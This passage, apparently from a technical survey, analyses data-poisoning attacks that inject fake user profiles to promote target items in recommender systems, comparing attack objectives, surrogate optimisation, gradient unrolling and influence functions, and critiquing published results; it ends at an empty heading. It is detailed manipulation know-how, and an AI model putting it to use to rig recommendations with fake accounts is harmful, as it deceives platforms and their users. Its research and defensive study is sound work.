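$$\min_{\hat X}\ \mathcal{L}_{adv}(R_{\theta^*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{train}(X, R_\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{train}(\hat X, \hat R_\theta)\Big)$$

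Here $X$ holds the genuine users' interactions and $\hat X$ the fake users' interactions, $\theta$ is the surrogate model's parameters, and $R_\theta$ and $\hat R_\theta$ are its scores for genuine and fake users. The inner problem imitates the platform's training on everything in its log. Tang and colleagues write the two groups as separate terms for clarity, but point out that in reality nobody can tell them apart. The attacker solves the outer problem and can change only $\hat X$.

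Fake users therefore count in the training loss but not in the attack objective $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$, since no one profits when a fake account sees the novel. The two functions can also differ in form. Tang and colleagues train their surrogate with a weighted squared error but use a softmax as the attack objective. In *FedRecAttack*, the recommender trains with BPR and the attacker minimises a margin. So "a BPR attack" could mean an attack on a model trained with BPR, an attack that uses the BPR formula as its own objective, or both. Results for one may not hold for the others.

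### The BPR form

With the target in the positive slot and its competitors in the negative slot, the attack objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\sum_{u\in U_t}\ \sum_{j\in C_u} \ln\sigma(s_{ut}-s_{uj})$$

where $U_t$ is the set of genuine users who have not interacted with the target and $C_u$ is the set of competitors that the attacker compares it with for user $u$. This is the loss the platform would minimise if every one of those users had bought the target and nothing else.

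The attacker would like the shop to train on the triple (Ana, novel, boots). The novel scores 0.28 for Ana and the boots 0.82, so the gap is −0.54, which adds 1.00 to the objective and gives a gradient weight of 0.63. But Ana never bought the novel, so the shop's sampler cannot draw this triple. It may well draw (Ana, tent, novel) instead, which pushes the novel's score down. The attacker can only add fake purchases, train a surrogate on the altered data and check whether the sum over genuine users has fallen.

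Tang and colleagues' softmax cross-entropy is a close relative. For each genuine user it takes the target's share of the exponentiated scores of the whole catalogue and penalises a small share:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\sum_{u}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ut}}}{\sum_{i\in I} e^{s_{ui}}}$$

If the catalogue held only the target and one competitor $j$, a user's term would be

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ut}}}{e^{s_{ut}}+e^{s_{uj}}} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{ut}-s_{uj})}} = -\ln\sigma(s_{ut}-s_{uj})$$

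which is the BPR form exactly. With more competitors the two differ. The softmax limits the total pull on the target from one user to 1 and divides a matching push among the competitors, with the largest part going to those that score highest. The BPR form adds a separate pull for every competitor, each up to 1.

The softmax also keeps pulling the novel up after it has reached Ana's top ten, which is all the attacker needs. Suppose the novel ties with nine other items at the top of her ranking and everything else scores far below. The novel's share is then 0.1, and the pull on it is still 0.9.

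### The sigmoid and the margin

For their smooth stand-in, Fang and colleagues took the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney loss, whose name comes from a statistical test that counts correctly ordered pairs, as AUC does. For each item $j$ in the user's current top $K$ it adds

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(s_{ut}-s_{uj})/b}}$$

where $b$ is a width that the attacker chooses. At $b=1$ this is $1-\sigma$ of the score gap, so the only thing that separates it from the BPR form is a logarithm. Without the logarithm a pair can add at most 1, however far behind the target is. With it, the penalty keeps growing, and a target 8 points behind adds 8.0. The 2018 attack applied the sigmoid to a recommender that ranks items by random walks over a graph of users and items. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, applied it to the scores of a matrix factorisation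 model, which they trained with squared error and not with BPR.

*FedRecAttack* compares the target with a single competitor, the last item in the user's top $K$. If $x$ is that item's score minus the target's, the loss is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x, & x \ge 0 \\ e^{x}-1, & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

While the target is outside the list, the slope is 1 at any distance. Once it is inside, the slope decays exponentially towards zero.

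The table below gives the gradient weight for each pairwise function, which is how fast the attacker's objective improves as the target's score rises. The score gap is the target's score minus the competitor's, so a negative gap means the target scores lower.

| Score gap | −8 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR form | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0003 |
| Sigmoid, width 1 | 0.0003 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.0003 |
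| Margin, *FedRecAttack* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.0003 |
| Margin, CLeaR as printed | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At width 1 the sigmoid's weight is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is the BPR weight $1-\sigma$ multiplied by $\sigma$, the model's current probability for the attacker's preferred order. This extra factor is about a half for a user who is close to seeing the target and almost zero for one who is far from seeing it.

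Suppose the target is 8 points behind for 900 users and 2 points behind for another 100. Under the BPR form, the 900 users account for 91% of the total weight, although the available fake accounts may not be able to raise the target's score by 8 points for them. Under the sigmoid, the 100 users account for 97%. The gradient moves the target's single embedding along the weighted sum of the users' embeddings, so these weights affect which group it mainly moves towards. If the two groups' embeddings were at right angles and of equal length, the BPR form would move the target about ten times as far towards the 900 as towards the 100, and the sigmoid would move it about 35 times as far towards the 100 as towards the 900.

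This favours the sigmoid only if some users are within reach. A new product may be 8 points behind for every user, and then the sigmoid's gradient is so small that the optimisation hardly starts, while the gradients of the BPR form and the *FedRecAttack* margin stay at full strength. A larger width helps, since at $b=4$ the weight at a gap of −8 is 0.026, about two-fifths of its value at zero, but it also makes the sigmoid distinguish less between near and distant users.

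The right width depends on the scale of the scores, so the width-1 row is only an illustration. Fang and colleagues' default in 2018 was 0.01, because random-walk scores are probabilities and therefore small. Even 0.01 may have been too wide for MovieLens-100K, one of their datasets. Their walk jumps back to its starting user with probability 0.3 at every step, so by a rough count it spends at most 20% of its time on films that the user has not rated. The dataset has 1,682 films, which makes the average probability about 0.0001. A film with ten times the average would still score above an obscure target by only an eighth of the width, and over that range the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so every user gets nearly equal weight.

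Fang and colleagues credit the loss for their attack's large advantage in short lists. With 3% fake users and randomly chosen targets on MovieLens-100K, the attack's hit ratio was 0.0243 at $K=20$, about twice that of the best competing attack, and 0.0066 at $K=5$, more than nine times that of the best competitor. The rough count makes that explanation doubtful. The comparison does not test it either, because the competing attacks choose fillers by different rules instead of using the same procedure with another objective.

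CLeaR, the attack in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, takes its margin from *FedRecAttack*, but the printed formula reverses the difference to the target's score minus the last item's. The direction is still right, because CLeaR's attacker maximises the objective and *FedRecAttack*'s minimises it. However, $g$ is not symmetric, so the reversal also mirrors the weights. As printed, the target gets full weight from users whose lists it has already entered and almost none from users whose lists it is far from entering, and the objective can grow without limit by raising the target's score for users who already see it. This could easily be a misprint. The attack's public code would show which version the experiments used.

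### Random competitors and the top of the list

An attacker also has to choose which items go into $C_u$. BPR training draws its negatives from the whole catalogue, but doing the same in the attack objective is a mistake. Suppose the target ranks 3,000th of 5,000 items for every user. A broad attack would lift it to 1,000th place for everyone, while a narrow attack would lift it to 5th place for a tenth of the users and do nothing for the rest. The broad attack is far better by the share of random competitors that the target beats, which rises from 40% to 80%, compared with 46% under the narrow attack. But the broad attack's hit ratio at 10 is zero, while the narrow attack's is 10%.

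The BPR form has the same weakness, though it does not count pairs in quite this way. Suppose that for some user ten items score 2 points above the target and the other 4,989 score 2 points below it. Each of the ten has a weight of 0.881, for a total of 8.8. Each of the others has a weight of only 0.119, but their total is 595. More than 98% of the weight is therefore on items the target already outranks. The softmax does somewhat better, with about 10% of its weight on the ten leaders.

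In both the 2018 and 2020 attacks, Fang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the target only with items in the user's current top $K$. The attacker has to recompute that list as the surrogate changes, because an item that drops out no longer matters. A hit requires the target to beat only the last item on the list, but the sum still includes all the others. If the first item on Ana's list were 8 points ahead of the novel and the tenth 2 points ahead, the BPR form would put slightly more weight on the first, while the sigmoid would put nearly all the weight on the tenth.

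*FedRecAttack* keeps only the last item of the recommended list in its objective, which is the item the target must outscore for a hit. This leaves little margin for error. The victim model's scores will differ from the attacker's estimates, so a target that barely enters the estimated list may miss the real one. Zhao and colleagues call this margin a weak constraint for a similar reason. However, the attacker's limited data happens to add some margin. The attacker sees only a small public part of each user's history, 1% by default, and MovieLens-100K users have watched 106 films on average. The attacker's estimate of a user's top ten can therefore include films the user has already seen, which the real recommender leaves out. Including these films can raise the tenth item's score but not lower it, so for the same embeddings the attacker tries to beat a score at least as high as the real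 one.

An attacker can also concentrate the attack by restricting the sum to fewer users. Fang and colleagues did this in their 2020 attack, using a subset of influential users. They estimate how much the target's predicted scores would change if a given user's ratings were removed from the training data, then greedily pick the users whose removal would change them most. Unlike the sigmoid, this method favours users whose data affect the target's score, even if the target is far from entering their own lists. The estimate adds up absolute changes, so a user whose ratings lower the target's score can count as much as one whose ratings raise it.

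### How a pairwise objective hurts the items people like

An attack objective that depends only on the gap between two scores improves equally whether the target's score rises or the competitor's falls. Zhao and colleagues worked out that, with the sigmoid, one gradient step moves the target's embedding towards the user's and moves every other item in the user's top $K$ away by a matching amount. The model predicts that the user likes the items in this list, and after training they are likely to include items the user does want.

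The BPR form behaves in the same way. If an attacker could apply one step for the triple (Ana, novel, boots) directly, with a step size of 0.1, the novel's score for Ana would rise from 0.28 to 0.35 and the boots' score would fall from 0.82 to 0.75. Half of the reduction in the gap comes from lowering the score of her best recommendation. Minimising the recommender's own loss, however, tends to raise the scores of items that she and people like her chose, so the two functions pull the same embedding in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues give this as the reason attackers solve two nested problems instead of adding the losses together.

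An attacker who only injects data cannot take this step on the victim's embeddings. The push on the boots reaches the victim only if the platform's training on the fake histories produces it. The derivation therefore explains why an optimiser might favour fake histories that also damage good recommendations, but it does not show how large the damage would be. The attacker has reason to avoid that damage, since a platform that monitors its accuracy might notice a drop.

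### DDSP and the squared difference

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is DDSP, short for Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Sequential Poisoning. It attacks sequential recommenders, and in place of a pairwise ranking loss it uses a squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk} = \sum_{u}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}(s_{ui}-s_{ut})^2$$

where $\Gamma_u$ is the user's top-$K$ list. If the target scores below a listed item, a gradient step raises the target and lowers the item. If the target scores above it, the step raises the item and lowers the target. At a tie neither moves.

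The name "dual promotion" overstates what this objective does. A new target starts below every item in the list, so the squared difference pushes preferred items down, just as a pairwise objective does. It pushes harder, because its weight is twice the gap. At a gap of −8 the weight is 16, compared with 1 for the BPR form, so this objective gives the most weight to users whose lists the target is least likely to enter. It does avoid pushing an item down after the target has caught up, whereas the BPR form still has a weight of 0.5 at a tie and continues to widen the gap after that.

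If the listed items' scores stay fixed, the sum of squares is smallest when the target's score equals their average, which also suits an attacker. With ten items scoring 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.9, the target settles at 1.45, in sixth place. That is enough for a hit, with some margin, without the target having to overtake the user's favourites. The sum of squares also pushes down the scores of items above the average and pushes up those below it, so the listed scores move closer together unless the recommender's own loss keeps them apart.

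DDSP adds two more parts, one of which is a contrastive regulariser that draws the target's embedding towards those of the listed items and away from the rest of the catalogue. Because Zhao and colleagues consider the conflict solved, they train the surrogate on the sum of the recommendation loss, the squared difference and the regulariser, without a nested problem. They use BPR to explain the conflict but not to train the surrogate behind their results, where the recommendation loss is binary cross-entropy.

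The other part generates the fake histories. Starting from a random item, the surrogate repeatedly recommends next items and adds one of them to the history. Without a further constraint, a surrogate that has learned to favour the target inserts it repeatedly, which looks suspicious and links the target to few other items. DDSP therefore scores each candidate history by combining the surrogate's predicted preference for its items with the average distance between their embeddings. It selects items either greedily or with beam search, which keeps several partial histories as candidates.

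The sum in the attack objective includes the fake users as well as the genuine users whose histories the attacker can see. Raising the target in a fake user's list does not improve the hit ratio, but it probably makes the generator more likely to include the target when it produces that user's history.

### What DDSP achieved

The experiments used three Amazon datasets: Toys (19,412 users and 11,924 items), Beauty (22,363 users and 12,101 items) and Sports (35,598 users and 18,357 items). The attacker had fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones, each with a history of average length, and a surrogate model trained on 10% of the real interactions. The target was an unpopular item. The surrogate had the same architecture as SASRec, a recommender built on self-attention. The victim models were SASRec and CL4SRec, which adds contrastive learning. Accuracy is the share of users whose held-out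 last item appears in their top ten. The attack was compared mainly with two other optimised attacks, CLeaR and SSL-attack. SSL-attack generates fake sequences with a generative adversarial network.

All figures below are for lists of ten, averaged over five runs, with DDSP in its beam-search version.

| Dataset and victim | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random fake users | Accuracy, DDSP | Target hit ratio, CLeaR | Target hit ratio, SSL-attack | Target hit ratio, DDSP |
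|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.0770 | 0.0730 | 0.0732 | 0.0351 | 0.0245 | 0.0429 |
| Beauty, CL4SRec | 0.0756 | 0.0727 | 0.0733 | 0.0034 | 0.0267 | 0.0317 |
| Sports, SASRec | 0.0368 | 0.0350 | 0.0355 | 0.0298 | 0.0287 | 0.0594 |
| Sports, CL4SRec | 0.0369 | 0.0348 | 0.0364 | 0.0185 | 0.0327 | 0.0407 |
| Toys, SASRec | 0.0833 | 0.0801 | 0.0817 | 0.0226 | 0.0430 | 0.0466 |
| Toys, CL4SRec | 0.0827 | 0.0798 | 0.0800 | 0.0197 | 0.0406 | 0.0432 |

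On Beauty with SASRec, 224 fake accounts raised the target's hit ratio from 0.0001 to 0.0429, or from about two users to about 960 in a population of 22,363. DDSP had the highest hit ratio in all six rows, by a wide margin on Sports with SASRec and a narrow one on Toys.

The accuracy results are weaker evidence for the theory. On Beauty with SASRec, DDSP reduced the recommender's accuracy by about 5%, from 0.0770 to 0.0732. Random fake users lowered it slightly more without promoting the target items, whose hit ratio was 0.0001. In every row, random accounts reduced accuracy at least as much as DDSP did. So fake users alone seem enough to explain most of the drop, whatever the attacker's objective, and the conflict between the losses may explain only a small part of it.

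Displacement, where the target enters a user's list and may push out an item the user wanted, explains even less of the fall in accuracy. Without an attack, SASRec's accuracy on Beauty was 0.0770 at 10 and 0.1098 at 20, so each place from 11th to 20th held the right item for about 0.3% of users on average, and 10th place perhaps for 0.4%. If 4.29% of users lose their tenth item to the target, accuracy at 10 should fall by about 0.0002, but the observed fall was 0.0038.

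Zhao and colleagues conclude that DDSP has the lowest impact on accuracy of any attack they tested, but most of the differences are small and the ranking changes between rows of their results. On Beauty with SASRec, CLeaR left accuracy at 0.0727, a difference of about 11 fewer users than with DDSP. On Toys with SASRec, SSL-attack left it at 0.0825, better than DDSP's beam-search version and equal to its greedy one. The one large difference is on Beauty with CL4SRec, where SSL-attack halved accuracy to 0.0372. The paper reports averages without any measure of the spread between runs, so it is hard to know which of the smaller differences are real. In a plot of ten users' embeddings, CLeaR seems to draw users away from the items they like and DDSP does not. The plot adds little evidence, because the method that flattens the embeddings into two dimensions does not preserve distances.

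Removing parts of DDSP shows how much the squared difference contributes by itself. With SASRec as the victim and greedy selection, the hit ratio on Beauty was 0.0303 for the squared difference alone, 0.0334 with the regulariser added, and 0.0404 with the diversity step as well. On Sports it rose from 0.0348 to 0.0461 and then 0.0546. On Toys it barely changed, at 0.0406, 0.0410 and 0.0402. The squared difference produced most of the effect on all three datasets, but on Beauty its hit ratio alone was lower than CLeaR's 0.0351.

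Zhao and colleagues also compared attack objectives directly by replacing the squared difference with the margin against the last item in the list and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. The squared difference gave a higher target hit ratio and better accuracy on all three datasets and both victims, though they report the values only in a chart. They do not state whether the margin version kept DDSP's joint training, which limits what the comparison proves. They argue that conflicting objectives need nested optimisation, so by their reasoning joint training would hurt the margin version.

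That comparison leaves out the BPR form, the sigmoid and the softmax, so the argument for preferring one of those three is based on their gradients, not on measured hit ratios. The result is also not what the gradient table would suggest, because the squared difference gives distant users the most weight of any function here, yet it beat a margin that weights all unreached users equally. Either the resting point in the middle of the list matters more than how the weight is spread over users, or the joint training favours the squared difference.

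The random attack achieved nothing, although the pull-and-push estimate predicts that it should work. Beauty has about 16 interactions per item, so 224 fake accounts should supply roughly 14 pulls for every push, more than enough to lift the target above a strong competitor. But the estimate assumes that fake and genuine users share an embedding, and random fillers do not bring that about. A sequential model also computes each user's embedding from their recent items instead of learning it separately, so an estimate based on matrix factorisation may not apply. In the 2018 experiments on the graph-based recommender, 1% random fake users did work on sparse data, raising a random target's hit ratio from 0.0019 to 0.0377 on Amazon Instant Video. Sparse data evidently makes promotion possible but does not guarantee it, and how much the choice of fillers matters depends on the model.

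## Computing fake profiles against a pairwise-trained model

Searching for good fake data takes a lot of computation because a promotion attack is a nested optimisation problem. Fake purchases change recommendations only through training, so to compare two sets of fake histories the attacker has to train a surrogate model on each.

Trying every possible set of fake profiles is impractical. One fake account in the five-product shop has 32 possible histories, and testing each one takes a separate training run. Tang and colleagues tested their attack on Gowalla, a record of check-ins by 13,100 users at 14,000 venues, where 1% fake users means 131 accounts. Those accounts have about 1.8 million cells to fill, and the number of ways to fill them has more than 500,000 digits.

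### The loop on a surrogate

The usual method optimises the fake histories by gradient descent, treating their cells as continuous values although each must be 0 or 1 in the finished attack. In each iteration, the attacker trains the surrogate on the genuine and fake data together and computes the attack objective from the genuine users' scores. The attacker then computes the gradient of the objective with respect to each fake cell, shifts the cells in the direction that lowers the objective, and rounds them to 0 or 1.

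Tang and colleagues first ran this loop on artificial data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake ones and 300 items. They used weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF) as both the surrogate and the victim. WRMF uses squared error to fit 1 to filled cells and 0 to empty ones, and gives the filled cells more weight. With 50 rounds of 100 training steps each, the target hit ratio at 10 reached 0.568, and the recommender's accuracy hardly changed. There were 11% as many fake users as genuine ones, so this tested the optimiser under easy conditions.

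Tang and colleagues set a cell to 1 if it reached 0.2 and to 0 otherwise. If the attacker rounds after every step, as in their printed algorithm, adding a purchase is easier than removing one, because an empty cell has to gain only 0.2 in a single step while a filled one has to lose more than 0.8. Rounding also erases any smaller change, so small changes can't accumulate over several steps.

### The direct part and the training part of the gradient

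The hard step is differentiating back to the fake data $\hat X$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial \hat X}}_{\text{direct part}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}}_{\text{training part}}$$

The direct part is non-zero only if the model uses the interaction record when it computes a score. The training part measures how the fake data change the learned parameters $\theta^*$ and how those parameters change the scores. In matrix factorisation trained by gradient steps, a score is the dot product $p_u\cdot q_i$, which does not include the interactions, so the direct part is zero and the whole gradient comes from the training part.

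Tang and colleagues found that four earlier studies, published between 2016 and 2020, had left out the training part. Those attacks still had a gradient to follow because their surrogates had a direct part. One such surrogate is WRMF trained by alternating least squares, a method that holds the user embeddings fixed, solves for the item embeddings exactly, and then does the reverse. Without the extra weight on filled cells, the solution for item $i$ is

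$$q_i = (P^\top P + F^\top F + \lambda I)^{-1}(P^\top x_i + F^\top \hat x_i)$$

where the rows of $P$ and $F$ are the embeddings of genuine and fake users, and $x_i$ and $\hat x_i$ are the genuine and fake interactions with that item. The fake data now appear in the formula for the score.

If all user embeddings stay fixed, the scores of item $i$ depend only on the interactions with item $i$, so a fake purchase of boots changes the boots' scores but not the novel's. The boots' score goes up for Ana, whose tastes resemble the fake account's, and this helps a competitor of the novel. The direct part alone therefore makes the boots look like a bad filler. They are useful as a filler because they draw the fake user's embedding towards Ana's, and only the training part includes that effect.

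Some earlier work accounted for part of how training responds to fake profiles. In their 2020 attack, Fang and colleagues derived the gradient from the conditions that hold when training has converged. They let an item's embedding respond to a fake rating of that item but held the embeddings of genuine and fake users constant. The gradient therefore omits the changes in user embeddings through which filler items have their effect.

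To compute the training part exactly, the attacker differentiates through every training step. If one step is $\theta_l = \theta_{l-1} - \alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{train}$, the sensitivity of the parameters to the fake data follows

$$\frac{d\theta_l}{d\hat X} = (I - \alpha H)\frac{d\theta_{l-1}}{d\hat X} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{train}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\hat X}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last term is the new influence of the fake data at this step, and the first carries forward the influence of all earlier steps. Software for automatic differentiation does this without building $H$, but it has to store the parameters at each step. For the Gowalla surrogate, with embeddings of 128 numbers, one copy takes about 14 megabytes, so 1,000 steps would take 14 gigabytes.

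Truncated unrolling needs less computation because it differentiates through only the last few training steps. On the artificial data, unrolling 5 of the 100 steps gave a hit ratio of 0.368, compared with 0.568 for unrolling all of them. Tang and colleagues warn that the result could differ on other data and with other surrogates.

Computing more of the gradient does not always make the attack stronger. Tang and colleagues also built a surrogate called ItemAE, an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs each item's column of interactions and therefore has a direct part. On the artificial data, adding the training part to ItemAE's gradient improved the attack considerably, but the exact gradient did worse than a truncated one. Tang and colleagues suspect that some noise helps the search escape poor local solutions. On Gowalla, the training part mostly gave ItemAE no advantage, but it did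 help WRMF, where the version with 10% of the steps unrolled beat the direct-part version on most victims.

### Influence functions

Influence functions offer a way to estimate the effect of a data change without retraining. At the end of training the gradient of the loss is zero. If the weight of one training example changes slightly, the parameters must shift to make the gradient zero again, and the Hessian determines how far. For the removal of user $k$'s rating of item $j$, the approximate change in user $o$'s predicted score for the target $t$ is

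$$\Delta \hat r_{ot} \approx \frac{1}{|E|}\,\nabla_\theta \hat r_{ot}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(k,j)$$

where $|E|$ is the number of ratings and $\ell(k,j)$ is the loss on the removed one.

A one-parameter model shows when the influence function's estimate is accurate. Suppose the model predicts an item's average rating, which is 3. With 100 ratings, removing a 5 lowers the average by 0.0202, and the estimate is 0.0200. With only five ratings, removing a 5 lowers it by 0.5, and the estimate is 0.4. If an attacker adds 88 fives to those five ratings, the average rises by 1.89, to 4.89, but the summed estimates predict a rise of 35 on a five-point scale. The approximation is therefore worst when an item has few real ratings and the attacker adds many fake ones, which is the usual situation in a promotion attack.

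Fang and colleagues avoided that problem by using influence functions only to pick the 400 influential users in their attack objective. They then computed the ratings of one fake account at a time, refitting the model before adding the next. They let ratings vary continuously, added a penalty that pushed most of them towards zero, and kept the 20 items with the largest values as fillers.

They tested the attack on Amazon's digital music ratings (8,844 users and 15,442 items) and on Yelp (11,534 users and 25,229 items). With 1% fake users, the hit ratio at 10 rose from 0.0017 to 0.2567 on the music data and from 0.0015 to 0.4415 on Yelp. Influence functions contributed little to this increase. Without them, using all genuine users in the objective, the hit ratios were 0.2492 and 0.4323. With 0.5% fake users on Yelp, this simpler version did slightly better, at 0.2304 against 0.2262.

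Even an older attack with random fillers reached 0.4162 on Yelp with 1% fake users, probably because of the victim's training loss. That loss sums squared errors over existing ratings only, so users who have never rated the target do not lower its score, whereas under BPR they would. Only the target's few real ratings counteract a hundred fake top ratings, so the Yelp figures may well overstate what the same accounts could do against BPR.

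### What BPR adds to the difficulty

In a squared-error loss, a fake cell appears as a number that the model tries to match, and the loss has a simple derivative with respect to it. In BPR the cell has no such place. It decides which triples exist. One way to make this differentiable is to give each possible triple a weight:

$$-\sum_{v}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \hat x_{vi}\,(1-\hat x_{vj})\,\ln\sigma(s_{vi}-s_{vj})$$

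Here $v$ runs over the fake users. When every $\hat x$ is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary BPR sum for those users, and for values in between it has a gradient with respect to $\hat x$.

The sum has nearly 200 million terms per fake user on a catalogue the size of Gowalla's, and the small sample that BPR trains on gives the attacker little information. The average Gowalla user has about 32 training interactions, so with one negative per interaction, a pass through the data touches at most 64 of the 14,000 venues for a fake user with a history of that length. A venue outside the fake history can appear only as a negative, so the attacker has to evaluate separately the triples that would show the effect of adding it. The result also depends on the random draws, and the victim will make different ones. An attacker could average over several surrogate runs, but each run adds computation.

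BPR also lacks the exact solution that made the older attacks cheap. If the user embeddings stay fixed and training covers all triples, the best embedding for item $i$ satisfies

$$2\lambda q_i = \sum_{u\in U_i}\sum_{j\notin I_u^+}\big(1-\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj})\big)p_u \;-\; \sum_{u\notin U_i}\sum_{k\in I_u^+}\big(1-\sigma(s_{uk}-s_{ui})\big)p_u$$

where $U_i$ is the set of users who chose the item. These are the pulls and pushes described earlier. The unknown $q_i$ sits inside every sigmoid, alongside the embeddings of the other items, so no matrix inversion will produce it. The attacker has to iterate.

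Influence functions can in principle be used with this loss, since they need only second derivatives, but the Hessian causes two problems. First, a triple contributes curvature in proportion to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 at a score gap of zero and 0.007 at a gap of 5. After long training most triples contribute almost nothing, so the estimate depends heavily on the regularisation weight. The second problem affects matrix factorisation under any loss. Rotating all the embeddings together changes no score and no embedding's length, so the loss is flat along those directions and the Hessian has no inverse. With 64-dimensional embeddings, the size that Fang and colleagues used, there are 2,016 such directions. A small damping term solves this problem because the scores do not change along these directions either, but the printed formula does not include one.

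The all-or-nothing cells cause trouble in graph-based models too. In *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, Wang, Liu and Shen (2022) studied LightGCN with a different kind of attacker, a seller who persuades genuine users to interact with the target, for example by sending vouchers. LightGCN passes embeddings along the recorded interactions when it computes a score, so the score's gradient with respect to those interactions has a direct part, and they used only that part on an already trained model. They found the gradient noisy because real interactions jump from 0 to 1 while the gradient describes tiny changes. They therefore left out users with a low predicted score for the target, who are unlikely to see the item after one step and whose contributions can point to the wrong interactions. The sigmoid objective has a similar effect because it gives distant users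 little weight.

### When the surrogate and the victim differ

Before 2020, most tests of optimised attacks used the same model as surrogate and victim. Tang and colleagues used WRMF as the surrogate to compute 131 fake Gowalla users, unrolling 10% of the training steps, then trained six recommenders on the poisoned data. They promoted five target items together and counted a hit if any of them appeared in a user's top 50, so the hit ratios are higher than they would be for a single target. The table shows the hit ratio for popular targets (the top 5% of items by clicks) and obscure ones (the bottom half).

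| Victim | Popular targets, no attack | Popular targets, attack | Obscure targets, no attack | Obscure targets, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 0.0005 | 0.0183 |
| ItemAE | 0.1043 | 0.1268 | 0.0005 | 0.0139 |
| NCF (neural) | 0.1177 | 0.1254 | 0.0018 | 0.0175 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.0957 | 0.1682 | 0.0025 | 0.0114 |
| CML (distance-based) | 0.1159 | 0.1595 | 0.0019 | 0.0174 |
| ItemCF (nearest-neighbour) | 0.1498 | 0.2554 | 0.0069 | 0.0194 |

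The fake users worked on every model, and for popular targets they gained more on three of the other models than on WRMF itself. None of the six victim models trains with BPR. The most similar is collaborative metric learning (CML), which scores an item by its distance from the user and uses a hinge loss to keep a user's chosen items closer than the rest. The attack's gains on CML were close to those on WRMF.

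Tang and colleagues conclude that obscure items are harder to promote. Obscure targets did end with lower hit ratios than popular ones, never reaching 2%, and their absolute gains were smaller on most victim models. NCF is an exception, with a gain of 0.0157 for obscure targets and 0.0077 for popular ones. Relative to their starting hit ratios, obscure targets gained far more on every victim model.

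The low final figures also suggest that the pull-and-push estimate can overstate an attack's effect. Gowalla's density of 0.29% gives more than three pulls per push at 1% fake users, enough under that estimate for the target to match a strong competitor. Most users still did not see the target, probably because 131 accounts cannot resemble 13,100 people with different tastes.

### RAPU and incomplete data

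Real attackers would have worse information than these tests assume. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (2021), Zhang, Tian and colleagues studied an attacker whose copy of the interaction data has missing and false entries. They simulated this by keeping 90% of the real interactions and adding 10% random false ones.

Their first method, RAPU-G, keeps the nested problem and adds a statistical model of the damage. For each user and item, the model estimates the share of interactions that survived and the share that nobody altered. The surrogate then learns mainly from cells that look genuine.

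The second method, RAPU-R, avoids repeated retraining. It assumes that a few fake users hardly change any embedding except the target item's, so one trained surrogate model is enough. It starts with the direction in which the target's embedding should move, works out which fake user embedding would pull it that way, and then selects popular items that would give the fake user that embedding. RAPU-R ran more than ten times as fast as Tang's attack.

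The table gives hit ratios at 50 for five targets with 1% fake users, which is 9 accounts on MovieLens-100K and 80 on Amazon Instant Video. The two RAPU methods and Tang's attack all used a WRMF surrogate.

| Data and victim | No attack | Random fillers | Tang's attack | RAPU-G | RAPU-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, WRMF | 0.0541 | 0.0604 | 0.0719 | 0.0779 | 0.0843 |
| MovieLens, NCF | 0.0814 | 0.1108 | 0.1353 | 0.1431 | 0.1413 |
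| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.0679 | 0.0727 | 0.0775 | 0.0856 | 0.0793 |
| Amazon Video, WRMF | 0.0074 | 0.0709 | 0.0913 | 0.1087 | 0.1045 |
| Amazon Video, NCF | 0.0369 | 0.0839 | 0.1169 | 0.1471 | 0.1112 |
| Amazon Video, LightGCN | 0.0228 | 0.0674 | 0.1541 | 0.1808 | 0.1333 |

LightGCN is the most relevant victim here because its designers trained it with BPR, though Zhang and colleagues do not name the loss they used. It was the easiest model to manipulate on Amazon Instant Video. With 5% fake users, RAPU-G reached 0.4976 on LightGCN and 0.1709 on WRMF, the surrogate model. A mismatch between surrogate and victim therefore does not always weaken an attack. The two models differ in architecture as well as loss, so the result does not isolate the effect of BPR.

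This study also independently tests Tang's attack, which beat five older attacks in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset, victim and budget. But the attack depended on good data. When the share of false interactions on MovieLens reached 20%, it did no better against WRMF than the simpler attacks, while RAPU-G still clearly outperformed them.

RAPU-R's shortcut of treating some embeddings as fixed seems to fail as the attack grows. Against WRMF on Amazon Instant Video, its hit ratio rose to 0.1212 at 3% fake users, then fell to 0.1065 at 5%. We would expect this drop if the added accounts moved those embeddings.

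On the dense MovieLens data, RAPU-G with 3% fake users (28 accounts) raised the hit ratio for the least popular fifth of films only from 0.0000 to 0.0042. By the pull-and-push estimate, an obscure film in this dataset needs about 111 accounts to match a strong competitor. The agreement is only rough support for the estimate because WRMF does not use the BPR loss.

### IndirectAD and very small budgets

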